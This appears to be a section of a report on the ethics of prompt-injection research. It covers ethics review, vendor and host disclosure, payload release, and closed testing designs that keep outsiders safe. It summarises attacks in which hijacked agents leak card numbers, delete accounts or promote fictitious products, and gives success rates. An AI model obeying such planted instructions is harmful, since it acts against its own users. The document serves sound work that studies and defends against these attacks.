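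In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the volunteers and employees who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice deliberately flawed code. They sent small patches under false names that appeared to fix one bug but were meant to introduce another. If a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct version before anyone added the flawed one to Linux.

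The researchers did not ask their IRB beforehand because they did not think they were studying people. The board later decided that the work was not human-subjects research and gave them an exemption letter. The IEEE symposium accepted their paper.

The dispute became public in April 2021, when another member of the group sent patches that maintainers considered worthless. A senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the university. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from its researchers. They found that most were sound and that none of the deliberately flawed patches had entered the kernel. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew the paper.

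The comparison fits an injection disguised as a bug report well. In both cases, researchers say they are testing software or a process, while people who never agreed to help do the reading, checking and cleaning up. The board's letter did not restore the maintainers' trust.

But Wu and Lu wrote to particular maintainers and could stop a patch after each reply. Someone who publishes an injection doesn't know whose agent will read it and usually can't intervene before the agent acts. A flaw in Linux, however, could have reached a vast number of computers, while many injections affect one session at a time.

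#### Encore's censorship measurements

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) measured internet censorship through other people's browsers. Website owners added a short piece of code to their pages. When someone visited, the code made their browser try to load something from a site that might be blocked, and reported the result. The study collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, and most visitors did not know they were taking part.

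The danger was that a government might see someone's computer requesting a forbidden site. The researchers eventually limited the tests to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers already contacted when loading many ordinary pages.

The boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review the project formally, reasoning that it collected no personally identifiable information and was not human-subjects research. SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, published the paper with an unusual statement on the first page. In it, the program committee called the work controversial and refused to endorse the experiments, but said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their boards.

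So the conference gave weight to the authors' contact with ethics boards that had not examined the risk in detail. A conference could easily make the same mistake with planted injections by treating a "not human-subjects research" letter as ethical approval.

Of the three cases, *Encore* is technically the closest to a planted injection. A page made a visitor's software do something for a researcher, and other people could attribute the action to the visitor. The main difference is that *Encore* used an ordinary browser function and did not interfere with the visitor's task, whereas an injection makes an agent disobey its user, which is a greater intrusion. However, a request for a banned website might lead to an arrest, which an odd word in a summary could hardly do.

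#### Zurich's AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers wanted to know whether the comments would change people's minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first used the posts of the person being answered to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

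A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan in advance and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the community, whose rules required people to disclose AI-written comments.

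The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators complained. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, including consulting online communities before such studies. The researchers decided not to publish.

Like the Zurich team, researchers who post planted text on Reddit use a community's trust and its moderators' time without permission. But the Zurich team set out to change people's opinions, which was plainly research on human subjects. Most researchers who plant injections want to test their own agents and would prefer that strangers stayed away.

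The case also shows that early review can fail if researchers are free to ignore it. A US board has more power over studies that fall under the Common Rule, since it can demand changes, refuse approval or suspend a study. University officials cannot approve one that the board has not approved.

### Should review be compulsory?

The case for compulsory review is that researchers are poor judges of whom their work affects. Wu and Lu overlooked the maintainers when they decided that their study did not involve people. HHS requires every board to include someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. Such a member might ask what the injection would do to a stranger's agent. Unlike conference review, board review also happens early enough for the researcher to change the payload.

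Critics can reply that many boards know little about computer security, and the Minnesota and *Encore* decisions are good evidence of this. A board that has never seen an agent at work might take "test page" to mean a page that only the researchers' agent can read. A board can partly fix this by inviting outside experts, who may advise it but not vote.

Even with expert advice, the board's review would be limited because the approval criteria mainly concern risks to *subjects*. A parent who receives a false plea for money from their child's agent, or a moderator who has to clean up, may not count as a subject. Researchers must report unanticipated problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but only after the study has begun.

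Under the rule, boards also should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Those effects would probably include criminals copying a published attack. *The Menlo Report*, by contrast, asks researchers to consider how malicious people could use their results.

Many independent and company researchers also have no ethics board of their own. Some large companies, including Microsoft, run one, and commercial boards review studies for a fee. A compulsory fee and a wait of several weeks would be hardest on independent researchers, who find many security flaws. A long delay can leave users exposed to a flaw criminals already know about.

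*The Menlo Report* suggests that researchers also use self-assessment tools, but it recommends no particular means of enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, objected when the government asked for comments. EPIC (2012) urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow binding privacy laws instead of adopting principles that are unenforceable and give people few rights. The Zurich case supports EPIC's concern, although privacy law would do little about an injection that deletes files and collects no personal data.

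Requiring a full IRB review for every injection would be excessive. A researcher who uses an obscure page of their own to ask agents for one odd word needs much less scrutiny than one who asks agents to send email. Compulsory review would also achieve little if a board could dismiss the email study as a test of software. A better rule would require review whenever the payload could harm someone outside the study. The reviewer would have to understand agents, have no stake in the results and be able to stop the experiment.

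Conferences could enforce such a rule for university, company and independent authors by asking for proof that the review took place before the page went live. The rule would not apply to researchers who publish elsewhere, as Brave did when it described its Reddit test on its own website.

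## Who should be told, and when?

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has one owner, usually the software's maker, who can fix it before the researcher publishes. A researcher who plants an injection on a public website may also have to tell the platform that hosts it and any outsider whose agent has read it. The software's maker wants technical details and a few weeks before the flaw is made public, while a moderator mainly wants to know which post to delete. Someone whose agent has just published a login code needs to be told within minutes.

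It is also unclear what the vendor should fix. If David C is right that models may never fully separate instructions from data, no update will end the problem. A vendor can still block particular attack routes, for example by making the agent ask before it sends an email. *To Err is AI* (2024), which describes a trial scheme for reporting flaws in an open language model, left open what researchers should disclose, when, and what the vendor must then do, and practice still varies widely in 2026.

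### Whose flaw is it?

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) collected an unusually full set of vendor replies in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. They found that AI assistants often guess the wrong name when a user asks for popular software. An attacker can register that name, put an injection there and wait for an assistant to fetch it.

GitHub, where anyone can register an available name, replied on February 4 that the risk came from AI models and the tools built on them. Anthropic replied on May 7 that the affected tools were other companies' products and that its program excluded hallucinations. The makers of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, treated installing an add-on as a decision to trust it. Each organization followed its own rules, but together their replies left nobody responsible. Google, however, passed the report to a product team, and the coding assistant Cline said it would consider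 adding warnings.

How a researcher frames a report can also matter. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent, but the company treated this report as a complaint about the content of model responses and called it out of scope.

Independent bodies have not always been able to help when a company rejects a report. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes a report that OpenAI's bug program judged not applicable. MITRE, which runs the CVE list of known software flaws, could not assign a CVE number because ChatGPT is a web service that customers do not control. IPA, a Japanese agency, said OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from acting. The author then published as soon as possible, arguing that the leak was severe and that OpenAI could stop it by temporarily blocking ChatGPT from opening addresses supplied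 by users.

*Takedown* (2025) reports that indirect injection fell outside the security requirements of several coding-agent vendors because the user triggers the attack. However, a command-parsing bug in one agent received a CVE number, probably because it was an ordinary programming error.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington sent their findings on seven agentic browsers to the companies behind them. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, although the team had carried out a working attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The team had useful exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but found no clear way to solve the problem without making the browsers less capable.

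### How long do researchers wait?

Many security researchers give vendors 90 days before publishing a flaw. In March 2024, Nestaas and colleagues told the developers they believed were affected, and they published after the 90 days had passed. By then, Microsoft had acknowledged the problem and was building more protection.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically finds injections that work on web agents. The team tested it only on closed copies of websites. They reported specific attacks to the makers of two agents, Browser Use and Agent-E. As of June 16, 2026, the reports were still open and neither maker had responded. The team did not tell OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models powered the agents, because both companies had already studied this class of attack.

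That is a good reason not to report the general weakness again, but the team also had specific results that could have helped OpenAI. With GPT-4.1, the agent deleted the user's account in four of five runs. With GPT-4o, it started to follow the attack in all five runs but usually returned to its task, and deleted the account only once.

Szczepaniak and colleagues published in September 2026 while they were still notifying vendors. They withheld their dataset, the software that generates the attacks, and all system-specific details until every vendor had been told and given a standard period to respond. But their paper names nine products, gives a success rate for each and explains the principle of the attack. A vendor they had not yet reached could have learned of the problem at the same time as attackers.

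Spira and colleagues' July paper similarly lists Windsurf, a coding assistant, among the vendors they still intended to inform. In 13 of 20 trials with Windsurf, the attack had run the researchers' code on the test machine.

Guerra and colleagues reported a flaw to OpenAI, but it was separate from the false pages they had planted.

| Study | Vendors told | Response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
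| Nestaas and colleagues | March 2024 | Microsoft acknowledged the issues | After 90 days |
| *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* | By June 2024 | OpenAI: not applicable | June 2024, without an embargo |
| Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, first Comet flaw | July 25, 2025 | First fix within two days | August 20, 2025 (26 days) |
| Brave, Fellou browser | August 20, 2025 | None listed | October 21, 2025 (62 days) |
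| Brave, second Comet flaw | October 1, 2025 | None listed | October 21, 2025 (20 days) |
| Spira and colleagues | Replies from February to May 2026 | Many called it out of scope | July 2026, with some vendors still to be told |
| Syros and colleagues | By June 16, 2026 | None from the two agents' makers | 2026, with code |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Still under way in September 2026 | None reported | September 2026, with details withheld |

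### The disputed Comet fixes

Perplexity acknowledged the first Comet report on July 27, 2025, and made an initial fix. The next day, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found that the fix was incomplete and sent more details. On August 11 they gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. A test two days later suggested that the flaw was gone, so they published on August 20. Further testing showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and they reported it again.

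Readers therefore had a step-by-step account of the attack while some form of it still worked. The mistake is easy to make with prompt injection, because an attack may stop working when the vendor has blocked only one wording of it.

More time might have helped Perplexity close this route of attack. Trying several new wordings before publication might also have shown that the fix was weak. But an indefinite delay would have left Comet's users exposed to a risk they could avoid only if someone told them about it.

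### Can a competitor disclose fairly?

Brave makes a browser and was developing its own AI agent when it tested Comet. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib say so and explain that they examined other products to compare them with Brave's. They also say that a safer web benefits everyone, including Perplexity.

Brave's conflict of interest does not make its finding false. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and tried to fix it, and Trail of Bits, which Perplexity had hired, and the University of Washington team each found related weaknesses in Comet. But the conflict could still have affected which products Brave tested, when it published and how it presented the results. Brave's two 2025 posts both promote its plans for a safer agent, and neither reports what happened when Brave tried the same attacks on its own assistant.

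Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, accepted the finding but thought Brave was open to the same criticism. Brave had recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from a page's content, but nobody had yet shown how to do this reliably. Willison expected that no browser extension of this kind could be made safe.

Brave's deadlines do not show clear favouritism. One day after reporting the second flaw, Brave told Perplexity it would publish, but it agreed to delay publishing a flaw in Opera's Neon browser when asked. However, Opera is also a competitor, and Brave does not say whether Perplexity asked for more time. A company that tests its rivals could reduce suspicion by giving them all the same deadline and publishing its own product's results beside theirs.

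Other researchers have ties to the industry. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the University of Washington study, which found the main problem in four browsers, none of them Microsoft's. Two of the MUZZLE authors work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supported the research. Vendors also have a conflict of interest, since they decide whether a report counts as a flaw and may benefit if nobody hears about it.

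### Did anyone tell the host?

Li and colleagues put instructions on Reddit, as did Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, but neither team mentions telling Reddit before or afterwards in its account of the experiments. Nestaas and colleagues also put an injection in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, claiming the page was the only reliable source on their work, and several AI search engines repeated the claim. The team's disclosure and ethics statements mention AI developers but not GitHub. Any of these teams may have contacted the host without reporting it.

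Spira and colleagues reported the weakness to GitHub and to ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills. With approval from their ethics board, they registered the wrong names on both sites and put harmless copies of the real software there. They added the attack only on their own test machine, and removed the public copies at the end. They quote the hosts' replies, but do not say whether either host knew about the test entries while they were online.

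A host should be told about the flaw because it can act without waiting for the AI companies to improve their models. ClawHub, for example, replied on May 16 that it was considering reserving names that assistants were likely to guess and checking new names that closely resembled existing ones.

Telling the host in advance does little harm to a study that tests an agent, because the agent will not know that the host was told. The risk that the host will refuse does not justify keeping it uninformed, since the researcher can put the text elsewhere. Advance notice could spoil a study of how quickly moderators remove an injection. In that case, the researcher could ask the company for permission first and tell the moderators as soon as the measurement ends, though the moderators might still object, as moderators did after the Zurich experiment.

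### What about people whose agents obeyed?

None of the disclosure statements discussed here includes a plan for notifying outsiders whose agents followed a planted instruction. Most teams had little need for one because they kept their attacks away from the public. Li and colleagues needed one much more for their Reddit experiments, since a stranger's agent could have submitted a card number or emailed a parent.

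Removing a harmless test skill from the ClawHub marketplace would not remove it from the computers of people who had installed it. Their copies would work like the original skill but might miss its later updates. Spira and colleagues do not describe notifying people who had downloaded a copy.

Researchers usually do not know whose agent visited, but the vendor may be able to identify the user from its account records. A researcher could therefore give the vendor the time and network address of each affected visit and ask it to warn the user. They would need to agree on this before the test, because a vendor's bounty team may take weeks to reply or may reject the report.

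Researchers should tell affected users what their agent disclosed or changed and what to do about it. They can leave out the wording of the attack, which lets them warn users immediately without breaking an embargo. If the agent sent a false plea for money, the user also has to warn the recipients, because the researchers may not know who they are. If the agent only added an odd word to a summary, a public explanation after the study would probably be enough.

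### Should researchers publish the payload?

Developers need realistic attack text to test their defences. Khodayari and colleagues argue that withholding the injections they collected would stop companies from testing and fixing their agents. In laboratory tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, delayed injections succeeded 34.3% of the time without a detector, about 8% with existing detectors that the team retrained on similar examples, and 3.0% with the team's own detector. The team did not test its detector against an attacker who rewrites the text to evade it.

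Releasing injection text risks other people using it. Spira and colleagues refused to release their attack skill because it worked so well. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) argues that releasing its collection of injections helps defenders more than attackers, who already control their own pages. It adds that each example fits a simulated system and would need redesigning for a real one.

These positions are compatible, because the risk depends on how easily an attack transfers between models. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, used software to generate text that controlled an agent running on one Llama model but failed on two other models. By contrast, Spira and colleagues found that registering a single wrong name would have caught 38 of 40 attempts to install a popular skill, across four models.

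Researchers have handled release in several ways:

- **Open release.** Syros and colleagues published the code of their attack-finding tool. Anyone can check the work or test an agent with it, and anyone can also use it to prepare an attack.
- **Partial release.** Johnson and colleagues published their software but left the theft of login details off their demonstration site. This does little to stop someone who can run the software, which could find text for a single page and task in under an hour.
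- **Release on request.** OpenAI asked for the prompts behind *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) to stay out of public view, so other researchers had to request them. Szczepaniak and colleagues plan to share their generator only with vetted researchers. This slows misuse, but the researchers have to judge strangers' motives and may turn away people without a university or company behind them.
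- **A stripped dataset.** Khodayari and colleagues published about 15,300 injections without the addresses of the pages where they found them, and vet anyone who wants the full data. They also shared the injections with model providers and two security companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

Removing the addresses protects website owners from unwanted attention, but it does not make the injections less effective. It also may not fully hide the owners. An injection can itself contain a web address, as one example printed in the paper does, and a determined reader could search Common Crawl, which is public, for the injection's text.

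A sensible compromise is to give vendors the complete payload privately and publish a version that replaces the theft or deletion with a harmless action. The published version would still give defenders most of what they need, because a detector has to recognize how the text takes control of the agent, regardless of the action that follows. After a live placement, attackers may already be able to find the original text in search indexes and archives, so withholding it from the vendor would mainly hinder the defence.

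## How can harm to outsiders be avoided or limited?

Researchers protect outsiders most reliably by keeping injections off the public web, because agents outside the study can't be hijacked by an injection they can't reach, however dangerous its payload.

Zhang and colleagues refused to post text written to manipulate AI research agents because it could misinform people and leave false material in search indexes and web archives. One obscure test page may do almost no harm, but agents would encounter such pages more and more often if every research team felt free to publish one.

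The main objection is that researchers have no other way to test some products, such as OpenAI's and Google's research agents. Criminals can still attack these products, so users may stay exposed to a flaw that an honest researcher could have reported. But researchers can learn a great deal without publishing injections, which weakens this objection.

### Changing a page on its way to the agent

Interposition means changing a page's content on its way to the researcher's own agent. Zhang and colleagues did this in five steps:

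1. They put 176 questions to three open-source research agents and recorded every web address that the agents' searches returned.
2. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that came up most often, such as a Reddit thread about cancelling a subscription.
3. They had a language model write a passage promoting something fictitious and shorten it to about 13 words.
4. They ran the questions again with extra code around the agent's search function. The code let the real search run, looked for the chosen address in the results, and added the passage to that page's extract before the agent received it.
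5. They counted how often the page came up, and how often the agent's report cited it or named the fictitious product.

If the search did not return the page, the code did nothing. The test therefore kept one of a real attacker's main difficulties, being unable to force a search engine to show a particular page. No report named the product unless the agent had received the passage, so the mentions were not a coincidence.

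The searches returned the chosen page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. Agents that received the passage named the product 38% to 51% of the time. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer passage at the end. The passage made up less than 4% of the text they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the agents that received it named the product.

Interposition also makes it easy to compare different wordings. For questions about cancelling a Comcast service, the team tested seven versions of the passage, ranging from about 8 words to 131. In runs where the agent Co-STORM received the passage, it named the product 15% of the time with the 8-word version, 72% with 13 words and 100% with 21. On the live web, the researchers would have had to edit the same thread repeatedly and wait for the search engine to index each edit.

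They could also test a subject that would have been dangerous to test in public. After moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported similar manipulation, the team ran 460 questions about supplements and added a recommendation for a nonexistent compound. The searches returned the altered text 99 times, and 46 of the reports named the compound. On a real forum, people with health problems might have read the recommendation and tried to find the compound.

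The method has limits even for open-source agents. It assumes that the search engine would quote the added sentence in its short extract, but a real search engine may show other text from the page. Editing a page could also change its rank. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long moderators would leave the text up, or how search results change over time. These gaps could make the attack look stronger than it is. The tests could also understate the attack, because they always put the text last, where an agent is most likely to miss it, while a real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment up the page.

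### Simulated searches and shops

Researchers can also control the search results an agent sees. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent would recommend an attacker's product or service after reading manipulated pages. They saved real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. When an agent searched, their software returned ten saved results, with the first one or three replaced by attack pages. Unrelated follow-up searches went to the real search engine. The team also ran every question without attack pages for comparison.

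Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice most often, in 31.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Hidden instructions addressed to the agent worked in only 0.3% of cases on average, while a set of three pages that cited one another worked in 37.2%, so a study limited to prompt injections would have missed most of the problem.

In the simulation, they could also vary one factor at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one supporting source, 55% with two and 77% with three, provided the sources looked different. Moving the pages up or down the list made no significant difference.

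Because of this control, the first search for each task always returned the attack pages, so the 31.4% does not show how often an attack would succeed on the open web. Chen and colleagues say that their method leaves out live ranking, the preference for fresh pages and competition between sites. Zhang and colleagues used a real search to determine whether the agent saw the page, but they could add text only to pages that already existed.

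A simulated website serves a similar purpose. For what they called a real-world case study in *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) used a local copy of a shop for ethical reasons. The user asked an agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who praised its resistance to fingerprints. The researchers used an ordinary account to post an injection as a customer review, which sent the agent to web addresses they chose. The copy ran on Magento, software that many real shops use, so the page and the review form were realistic. But it had no moderators to remove the review and no spam filter like those a large shop might run.

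### A canary outside and the injection inside

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* combines a small live test with a closed one. The two-stage study examined whether tools that fetch outside content for agents, such as one that reads GitHub issues, would pass an injection on to the model.

In the first stage, the researchers put a canary, a fixed and meaningless string, somewhere they controlled on the outside service, such as the text of an issue, a message or a label's description. They called the tool with ordinary settings and checked whether the canary appeared in its output. If it did, someone else could get text into the tool the same way. They saved the output and removed the canary from the service.

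The researchers ran the second stage on their own machine, with the tool's software inside a container. After the canary arrived from outside, they replaced it with a real injection, let the tool continue, and checked whether the injection came out with its instructions intact. The injection never left their computer, so a stranger's agent could have found only a meaningless string.

The team confirmed that 95 of 177 tools were vulnerable this way. They skipped tests that needed a paid subscription they lacked, and any that would have destroyed something, affected resources outside their control or been visible to other people. The other 82 tools may therefore also be vulnerable. For example, one tool for the messaging service Slack may pass on instructions hidden in a user group's description, but testing it requires a paid workspace and permission to manage groups.

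The canary passes through GitHub or Slack but the injection does not, so the protocol cannot show whether the platform would have blocked, shortened or rewritten the injection. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if usable instructions reached the model's input, whether or not the model would follow them. They tested obedience in a separate demonstration with a local web page, a local agent and invented login data. When they asked the agent to summarize the page, it sent the data to a server they controlled.

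None of these methods fully tests an agent that fetches pages on its vendor's servers. Chen and colleagues tested commercial models inside their own search software, not in the vendors' finished products. A vendor could largely solve this problem by offering a test mode that lets researchers add text to the pages fetched in their own sessions. This would show what the real product does with the text, though it would not measure search ranking or moderation.

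### Safeguards for a page that goes live

Researchers who do publish can lower different factors in the harm estimate, *H* = *N* × *m* × *s*, where *N* is the number of visits by outsiders' agents, *m* is the share of those visits in which the payload applies, and *s* is the share of those in which the agent obeys. They can also make each hijacking less serious.

| Safeguard | What it lowers | How it can fail | Cost in realism |
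|---|---|---|---|
| Own domain | *N*, and work for moderators | Someone else buys the domain after it lapses | Agents may trust it less than a known platform |
| Invented search terms | *N* | An everyday search on a related subject finds the page | No competition from real pages |
| Harmless payload | Severity | An address in the payload changes hands | Agents may obey it more readily than a harmful one |
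| Secret token | *N* | The token leaks, or a vendor stores the page | The researcher has to send the agent to the page |
| Exclusion from search | *N* | Some crawlers ignore the request | No test of search |
| Visible notice | Severity for people, and perhaps *s* | An AI answer leaves it out | The notice may alert the tested agent |
| No storage of submitted data | Severity | A server log keeps a copy | Almost none |
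| Short exposure | *N* | Copies outlast the page | Search engines may not list the page in time |
| Monitoring with a stop rule | *N* after the first warning | Many readers leave no trace | The test may end early |
| Verified removal | *N* after the study | Archives and training data keep copies | None |

#### Keeping strangers away from the text

A secret token is the strongest of the ten protections because it can bring *N* close to zero. The researcher adds a long random string to the page's address and gives the full address only to the agent in the study. The server sends the injection only to visitors who use that address, and sends everyone else a harmless page. It doesn't have to guess from a visitor's behaviour whether the visitor is an agent.

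The string can still leak. The agent might paste the address into a search engine, or the vendor might keep a copy of the page and show it to another user. The researcher can make the token expire after a few minutes. Limiting the token to one request would be safer, but some agents fetch a page more than once and would get the harmless version the second time.

A token cannot limit who receives a payload posted on Reddit, because Reddit's server sends every visitor the same text. The researcher could write the payload so that it applies only if the user's request contains a random code. That would lower *m* instead of *N*. Szczepaniak and colleagues' delayed injections, which take effect only after the user says something ordinary, suggest that models can follow such a condition. But a model might ignore the condition and follow the payload without the code. The code could also distort the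 result, because an agent that finds its user's code on the page may treat the text as coming from the user.

Researchers can use a robots.txt file to request that crawlers not fetch a page, or a "noindex" tag in the page's code or headers to request that search engines not list it. The two conflict because a crawler that obeys robots.txt never reads the tag, and the search engine may still list the bare address if another site links to it. Crawlers can ignore both requests, and an agent that follows a link may never check for either, so a password is more reliable.

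Invented names and low-ranking pages protect outsiders less than a token does. Invented names also make the search part of the test easier than in a real attack, because no other pages compete for them.

#### Making an accident harmless

A harmless payload protects outsiders even if every other safeguard fails. However, it may overstate how well a harmful payload would work, because a model may add an odd word to a summary but refuse to send money. Researchers can measure the difference by testing both payloads on a closed copy of the page, then publish only the harmless one.

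If the study needs a form, the researcher can design it so that a stranger's data never leaves the stranger's browser. A short script on the page compares what the agent typed with the test card number and sends the researcher only "match" or "no match". The form should have no other way to submit, so that nothing is sent if the browser blocks the script. A "no match" means that somebody else's agent may have filled in the form, so the researcher can monitor for harm without collecting the number.

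A visible notice is harder to reconcile with the test, because a plain-text notice may make the tested agent suspicious. Agents that read only text will miss a notice shown as an image, like the one on Luo and colleagues' sites, but agents that work from screenshots will see the notice in either form.

If the injection tells an agent to open a certain address, researchers can use the page there to identify the test, name themselves and say that no data was taken. The agent sees this page only after following the instruction, so the explanation cannot affect its decision to do so. Someone who finds the visit in their agent's history can learn what happened, although most people will never look.

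The researcher can also measure how the notice changes the result. Suppose an agent obeys the injection in 40 of 100 closed runs without a notice and in 10 of 100 with one. A live test with the notice would then greatly underestimate the danger of a page without it, but the researcher would know this and could report it.

#### Ending the test in time

The minimum exposure time depends on the research question. A test with a secret token may need only a few minutes, but a test of search needs much longer. Google took up to two days to index the pages that Guerra and colleagues placed on their old domain or submitted by hand. The team first saw signs of AI companies' crawlers on the old domain after ten days, and took their final measurements on day 25, once results were reasonably stable between runs.

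Monitoring limits the damage during that time if the researcher decides in advance what will end the test. Suppose strangers' agents follow the injection at a steady average rate of λ times a day, independently of one another, and the researcher notices a fraction *d* of these cases. The researcher checks once a day and takes the page down at the first sign of trouble. The chance of seeing one on any given day is 1 − e<sup>−λ*d*</sup>, so the expected number of hijacked sessions before the page comes down is

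λ / (1 − e<sup>−λ*d*</sup>).

In the earlier invented example, the page was expected to cause 20 hijackings, so λ would be two-thirds per day if the page stayed up for 30 days. A researcher who noticed every case would expect about 1.4 hijackings before stopping, and one who noticed half would expect about 2.4. A researcher who noticed one in ten would expect about nine, even with the study ending after 30 days. The rule does nothing if the payload only changes a summary on somebody else's screen, because the researcher would notice no cases and *d* would be zero.

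It is safer to stop the experiment at the first sign that an outsider's agent has read the injection than to wait until one obeys it. On the researcher's own server, software can do this automatically by replacing the injection with harmless text after any unexpected request. But the first agent to read the injection may already have acted, which is enough to cause harm if the payload makes it send a false plea for money. A stop rule therefore suits payloads whose effects are small or easy to undo.

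After deleting the page, the researcher can ask search engines to drop it and web archives to stop showing it, then search for its canary and ask several AI search engines about it until none repeats it. Because some copies will remain out of reach, the researcher should also keep paying for any domain named in the payload. Guerra and colleagues do not mention checking for copies in their ethics statement.

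### A safer refrigerator experiment

Li and colleagues could have answered most of their questions about the fake German refrigerator without publishing the posts or the shop. The Anthropic agent they tested ran in a container, so a researcher repeating the study with a similar agent can control everything its browser receives.

The researcher would place a proxy, a program that passes on web traffic, between the agent's browser and the internet. When the agent opened the chosen Reddit thread, the proxy would return a saved copy with the lure added, and the browser would still show Reddit's address. When the agent followed the link, the proxy would return the shop's pages from the researcher's own computer. The researcher would register the shop's domain to keep others from using it, but leave it empty. The agent would have a test card number, as in the original study.

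This version could also correct a weakness in the original comparison. Agents in the Reddit trials had read a post telling them to complete the user's request on the shop's site, while agents in the direct trials had not. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two groups' results to the agents' trust in established platforms, but the post's wording could have caused it, whatever site the post was on.

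A better test would have three groups. One would read the post on Reddit, one would read the same words on an unknown forum, and one would go straight to the shop. If the first two groups disclosed the card details equally often, trust in Reddit would not explain the result.

The researcher could also run many more trials without putting more strangers at risk. All ten direct trials failed, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%. A hundred failures in a hundred trials would lower that limit to 3%.

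A closed test like this can reproduce most of the original findings:

- **Giving up the card after reading the post.** The agent sees the same post and the same form, so the researcher can measure this directly.
- **The difference between Reddit and a direct visit.** The third group makes this finding more informative.
- **The success of very simple posts.** The researcher can compare as many versions as needed.
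- **Finding the post through a search.** The closed test cannot show this. Li and colleagues' own step-by-step trials did not measure it either, because they began with the agent already at the post.

If the search step matters, the researcher can study it separately with a harmless page. The page would describe the fictional refrigerator, label it as fictional, and contain a canary but no instructions or form. If a search brings the agent to this page in 30% of trials, and the agent reveals the card details in half of the closed trials, the estimated success rate for the whole attack is 15%. The true rate could well be lower, because a search engine might rank a scam page below an honest one.

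A harmless page on the researcher's own domain does not show how a Reddit post would rank. To find out, the researcher could ask Reddit and the forum's moderators to allow a harmless post, or measure how often searches return existing threads, as Zhang and colleagues did. No closed test can show how long Reddit would leave the original post online, but Li and colleagues do not report that either.

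The redesign would not work for an agent whose browser runs on the vendor's servers, because the researcher could not insert the proxy. The researcher could instead put the shop on a live domain behind a secret token and send the agent there, but would lose the comparison with Reddit.

### Who has proposed or adopted these rules?

GitHub, Wikipedia and USENIX Security have rules that cover part of the problem, but none of them wrote those rules specifically for planted injections.

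Researchers have proposed other norms. Zhang and colleagues' objection to live posting is the strictest. The exclusions in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* are similar, but the team presents them only as limits on its own study. Chen and colleagues require anyone who wants their full attack files to agree not to deploy them or use them to influence live search results.

Several teams have used invented names, low search rankings, discarded form entries or page removal, but they did not all use the same measures, and none of these is an established standard. Secret tokens, stop rules and checks after removal have even less precedent in this field. None of the five live studies compared earlier describes using any of these three to protect outsiders, although web developers routinely use expiring private links and medical researchers often decide in advance what would end a trial.
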